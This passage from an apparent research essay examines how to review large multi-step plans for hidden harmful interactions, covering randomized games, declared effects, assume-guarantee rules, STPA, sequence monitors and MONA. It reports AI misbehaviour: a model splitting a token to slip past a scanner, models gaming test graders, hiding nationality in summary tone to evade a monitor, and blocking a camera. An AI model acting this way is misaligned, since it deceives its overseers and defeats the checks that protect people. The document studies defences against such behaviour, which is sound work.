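Ensuring that the randomness matters is also hard. A system rewarded for variety could rename the variables in a program, or reword the steps of a plan, and keep the harmful part. Pfau and Irving suggest limiting Bob to tests that a short instruction can describe, since no short instruction describes an arbitrary renaming. They don't know whether the game would still work between players with limited computing power, and warn that Alice and Bob might collude if the two shared a hidden aim.

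A commenter on the post objected that catching most sabotage doesn't require randomness. If a person would recognise the problem once it was pointed out, developers can reward a critic or a debate opponent for pointing it out. A reply gave two cases where this might fail. In the first, it is hard to find an explanation that a person would accept. The second resembles the review of plans, because the system prepares the harm over several steps and each check covers too few of them to reveal it.

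Another objection was that Bob can reverse any of his tests. If he can label harmful plans evil, he can also label harmless ones evil, and he would do so against an Alice who always behaved well. The game might then push a well-meaning planner into proposing harmful plans about half the time, and the critic saw no way to bring that share close to zero. The reply was that if nearly all high-scoring answers are harmless, an Alice who always behaves well is already close to choosing evenly among them and has little reason to change. But this helps only when harmful answers are rare, and a later reply raised doubts that the game could keep the total chance of harm low in high-stakes cases such as hidden backdoors in code.

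A reply also described an experiment that would count as evidence that the game works. Researchers would train a model to write code with security flaws, then have it play the game and see whether the flaws fell back to their normal rate.

The critic preferred to penalise an AI system for departing from what a person would do at each point, because sabotage would often look strange by that standard. According to the reply, this would keep the system near human ability and require a steady supply of human examples. A planner trained that way would be easier to review, but it might no longer find the plans people wanted from it.

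## Exposing interactions whatever the decomposition

Regrouping the steps of a plan, whether by judgment or at random, exposes an interaction only if the same reviewer sees all the steps involved. But if each step came with a short statement of its effects, a hospital could find an interaction by comparing the statements, without showing anyone the steps together. It would then matter much less who divided the plan.

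### Declared effects

Suppose the hospital requires a record, for every step, of whether it makes a power source unavailable and, if so, from when to when. Nine of the twelve steps affect no power source. Steps 3, 7 and 11 each make one unavailable, and a count shows how many are left.

| Time | Declared unavailable | Sources left |
|---|---|---|
| Days 3 to 6 | Generator | 2 |
| Days 7 to 13, apart from one hour | Generator, batteries | 1 |
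| One hour on day 11 | Generator, batteries, grid | 0 |
| Days 14 to 16 | Generator | 2 |

The count reaches zero on day 11 whether the hospital divides the plan into two, four or twelve units. The reviewer of step 3 only has to check that its declaration is true, which she can do without seeing steps 7 and 11. A computer could do the counting. In a 1,000-step plan, checking every declaration at one minute each would take about 17 hours, while examining every triple of steps would take nearly 1,400 years.

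Declarations would also have exposed the conflict between the hospital's new door signs and its emergency system. The declaration for the step that introduces the emergency system would have listed door numbers as something the system relies on, and the declaration for the step that replaces the numbers with letters would have listed them as something it changes.

This is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning, the method that Cobleigh and colleagues tested. Each part's assumption about the others comes with a guarantee that holds if the assumption does. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits the method to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. Unlike Hoare's rule for actions in sequence, it also covers parts that run at the same time. In the notation of *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013), ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means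 that any system that contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also has the property P. The simplest rule for two components is:

> From ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, infer that M₁ and M₂ together have the property P.

Here "true" means that M₂ needs no assumption. Let M₁ be unit C, which replaces the batteries, and let P be the condition that intensive care always has power. The assumption for unit C can be that either the generator or the grid is available throughout days 7 to 13. M₂ must then be all of the rest of the plan, because units A and D break this assumption only together. Unit A removes only the generator and unit D only the grid, so the hospital would miss the danger if it compared the assumption with the other units one at a time.

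Unit C could include the stronger assumption that the grid stays on. Unit D alone would then violate it, but so would many harmless plans that left the generator in place. The count adds up all the declarations at once, so no one has to choose between the weaker and stronger assumptions.

### What the declarations leave out

If step 3's declaration omitted the generator, the count would never fall below one. A single omission is enough to hide any danger that needs all of its steps. Hiding the excess discharge into the river would take four omissions, because if the factory left out only three of its ten discharges, the other seven would still total 105% of the daily limit.

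*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on agreements that bind AI agents, gives an example of an undeclared effect. A record may show that a payment was within budget, but a proof about that record can't rule out that the service also charged fees nobody recorded.

A planner that wants approval has a reason to omit effects, so it may be better to get the declarations from another source. *Soteria* (2026) attaches conditions to each tool an AI agent can use, so the same conditions apply in every plan that uses the tool. It also sets rules for the whole sequence of actions, such as allowing an agent to cancel a reservation only after looking it up. A computer can check the full sequence against such a rule, however the plan is divided for review.

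Rules can also require later actions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) includes rules that require a response to a trigger, such as a refund request, before the run ends. But someone has to choose the right rule. A rule that every disconnected power source must eventually be reconnected would still allow the hospital's fatal plan.

A planner could also declare too much. If it declared that every step might affect the power supply, the count would trigger an alarm for every plan, and reviewers would soon ignore the alarms.

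### Promises that depend on each other

Assumptions can be circular. Suppose the generator crew promises to keep the generator running as long as the batteries stay connected, and the battery crew promises to keep the batteries connected as long as the generator runs. These promises don't guarantee that both will stay on, because both crews could shut down at the same moment without breaking them.

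The difficulty is that each part of a system belongs to the surroundings of the others, as Abadi and Lamport point out in *Composing Specifications*. Their later paper, *Conjoining Specifications*, improves on the obvious way to write such promises by requiring the guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption. Under the obvious form, "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee", the generator crew could shut down on day 5 and escape blame because the batteries went off on day 6.

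With steps of one day, the generator must run today if the batteries were connected up to the end of yesterday. On day 1 there is no earlier day on which the other crew could have failed, so both crews must keep their equipment on. They must therefore also keep it on for day 2 and every day after.

This reasoning works for promises that something bad will never happen, but not for promises that something good will eventually happen. If each crew promises to restart its equipment once the other has done so, both may wait forever.

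*Compositional circular assume-guarantee rules cannot be sound and complete* (Maier, 2003) proves that if a compositional circular rule never approves a faulty system, it cannot prove every correct system correct. For a reviewer, this is better than a rule that sometimes approves faulty systems, because she may reject some safe plans but won't let a dangerous one through.

### Who chooses the vocabulary

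The count worked because the hospital asked about power sources. If it had asked which equipment each step put out of service, the answers for the three outages would have been three different items, and a search for steps that shared an item would have found nothing. Grouping the steps by piece of equipment failed for the same reason. Whoever chooses what to ask about decides which interactions can be found, so part of the original problem returns.

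The problem returns in a milder form, because adding a term to a declaration takes much less work than adding a reviewer. The hospital could ask about hundreds of kinds of effect. Engineers already combine several kinds this way. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) designed their contracts to cover both what a component does and other aspects of its behaviour.

The hospital can also keep the facts separate from the rules. Each step would list only plain facts, such as "generator away, days 3 to 16", and the engineers would write a separate rule that intensive care needs at least one of the three sources. If somebody discovered a new kind of danger, the hospital could add a rule and rerun the check without having anyone review the steps again. But this helps only if the steps already list the relevant facts. In 2017 nobody would have written a rule about helium and phones, and the hospital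 might not have thought to ask about helium either.

Writing good assumptions is hard even for ordinary software. *Handling state space explosion in verification of component-based systems* (2017) lists it among the method's main difficulties, along with dividing the system and avoiding circularity. Traditionally, people wrote the assumptions by hand, which strongly limited the method's practical use.

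### Checking the plan as a whole

Reviewers can keep their local checks and add others that cover the whole plan. The simplest is a limit on totals. It would catch the discharges into the river however the plan is divided, but somebody must know beforehand which quantity matters and how much is too much.

A *simulation* runs the plan on a model of the hospital. Its designers need to know how each step changes the hospital and which outcomes count as bad. They can then test events that aren't in the plan. Suppose the hospital postpones the battery and grid work by ten days, so that the batteries are away from day 17 to day 23 and the grid goes off for an hour on day 21. Under the declared dates, at least one power source is now always available. But if the generator comes back five days late, all three sources are again out at once on day 21. A simulation that included delays could find this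 overlap.

Simulations also have a granularity of their own. One that checked the power only at midnight would miss an hour's outage in the afternoon.

Nancy Leveson developed *STPA* (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method of looking for hazards in a whole system. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, such as a patient's death, and the conditions that could lead to them, such as intensive care without power. They then map who controls what. For each instruction someone can give, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, mistime it, or stop it too early or too late.

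In the hospital, turning off grid power is dangerous when neither the generator nor the batteries are working. Whoever gives that instruction therefore needs to know the state of both, but the plan made nobody responsible for telling her. The analysis starts from the loss, so it doesn't matter how the planner grouped the steps. The analysts still need to know which losses they care about, who controls what, and enough engineering to see when an instruction is dangerous.

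In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a threat scenario from a published safety case for an AI system and concluded that it can identify causes of harm that less structured analysis may miss. This is modest evidence because it comes from one analyst's work on one scenario. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) also found STPA useful for AI, but had to adapt it because AI systems are opaque and have uncertain capabilities and complex outputs.

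People can also check the whole sequence while a system is acting. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a long-running model that split an authentication token into two fragments to get past a scanner. OpenAI then added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When the company replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, but it gave no figures. A monitor like this could stop the hospital's workers just before step 11, but it couldn't undo what they had already done.

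### Rewarding one step at a time

Developers could also train the planner so that it gains less from using one step to prepare another. In *reinforcement learning*, an AI system tries actions, and training makes those that lead to reward more likely. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls reward hacking multi-step if at least two of the steps were necessary together but insufficient individually, which is close to the definition of an interaction.

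Ordinary training gives an action credit for all the rewards that come after it:

> *r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*ₜ

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) gives it credit only for its immediate reward plus an approval score:

> *r*ᵢ + approvalᵢ

The approval score is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its results. A system trained on this score can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. It still benefits from approval, as P4 assumes, but its reward at step 3 does not depend on what step 11 later achieves.

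Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. A grader checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model was often writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

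In another task, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. In the invented data, the applicant's nationality matched the "correct" decision 100% of the time, while cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

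The ordinarily trained model beat that ceiling. It wrote more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones, then used the tone to decide. The monitor almost never flagged anything. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to its decisions. In one run, the experimenters accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinarily trained model still hid nationality in the tone. So the monitor's penalty probably didn't cause the concealment.

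In the remaining task, the system was supposed to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so a system could earn extra reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original experimenters' released data, that the ordinarily trained system cheated 91.5% of the time, while the one trained with MONA never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

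These results depend on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also had a separate, unchanging model make the decision and based approval of the summary on the result. The system soon learned to convey nationality through tone again. In the grid task, Heath replaced the ideal approval score with one learned from examples. His best run showed no cheating, but the system behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, and a system that mostly fails at its task has little opportunity to cheat. He used 1,536 training steps, while the original experiment used about a million.

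MONA can't prevent reward hacking within a single step, so somebody must still decide how long a step is. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps safely shorter than any that could do unacceptable harm. They warn that this may severely limit strongly superhuman systems, and that nobody knows how severely. In a variant of the grid task, the system needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead the experimenters could let it optimise before it began to cheat. Designers of real systems won't know how many steps a harmful strategy takes, so they will have to guess cautiously.

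For training purposes, a planner that submits a finished plan has taken one very long step, which contains all three of the hospital's outages. To use MONA here, developers would probably have to get proposals from the planner one step at a time and score each one separately. They would also lose some good plans. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant, and a system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's systems. MONA also wouldn't prevent accidents like the hospital's, which nobody had any incentive to cause.

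### A combined procedure

A company could combine several of these measures for a plan that is too large to judge whole.

1. The planner commits to a final plan and declares the effects of each step, in terms that the reviewer has set. A computer checks the declarations against limits and rules for the whole plan.
2. An opponent of similar ability looks for missing declarations, steps that are too broad and combinations that no rule covers.
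3. The reviewer regroups the steps by what she wants to protect, and judges the new units.
4. A random draw, made after the planner has committed, adds further groups.

| Part | Failure it addresses | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Boundaries that separate interacting steps | Undeclared effects, and effects that no rule connects |
| Opponent | Omissions and details hidden inside broad steps | Errors it can't locate, or has a reason to ignore |
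| Regrouping | Units that suit the planner's purposes | Steps whose effect on what she values isn't apparent |
| Random groups | Groupings that the planner can predict | Interactions among many steps |

Suppose the planner leaves the generator out of step 3's declaration. The computer finds no conflict, but an opponent that reads "send the generator away for two weeks" should notice the omission. If the opponent misses it, the reviewer may still put all three outages in one unit. If she files step 3 under routine maintenance instead, there is a 63% chance that at least one of five random divisions into groups of six would put the outages together.

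These safeguards are not fully independent. If the planner describes step 3 as "begin phase two of the engine contract", the opponent, the reviewer and anyone who reads the random groups may all fail to see that the step affects the power supply. Nobody seems to have tested the four parts together, so it is unclear how often they would fail at once.

The four parts don't deal with a danger whose mechanism is unknown to both the opponent and the reviewer. If only the opponent knows it, the reviewer needs a way to test the objection. In 2017, an opponent that knew about helium could have told her to put a spare phone in a bag of the gas and wait. If no such test is possible, she has to decide whether to believe the planner or the opponent about something she doesn't understand.
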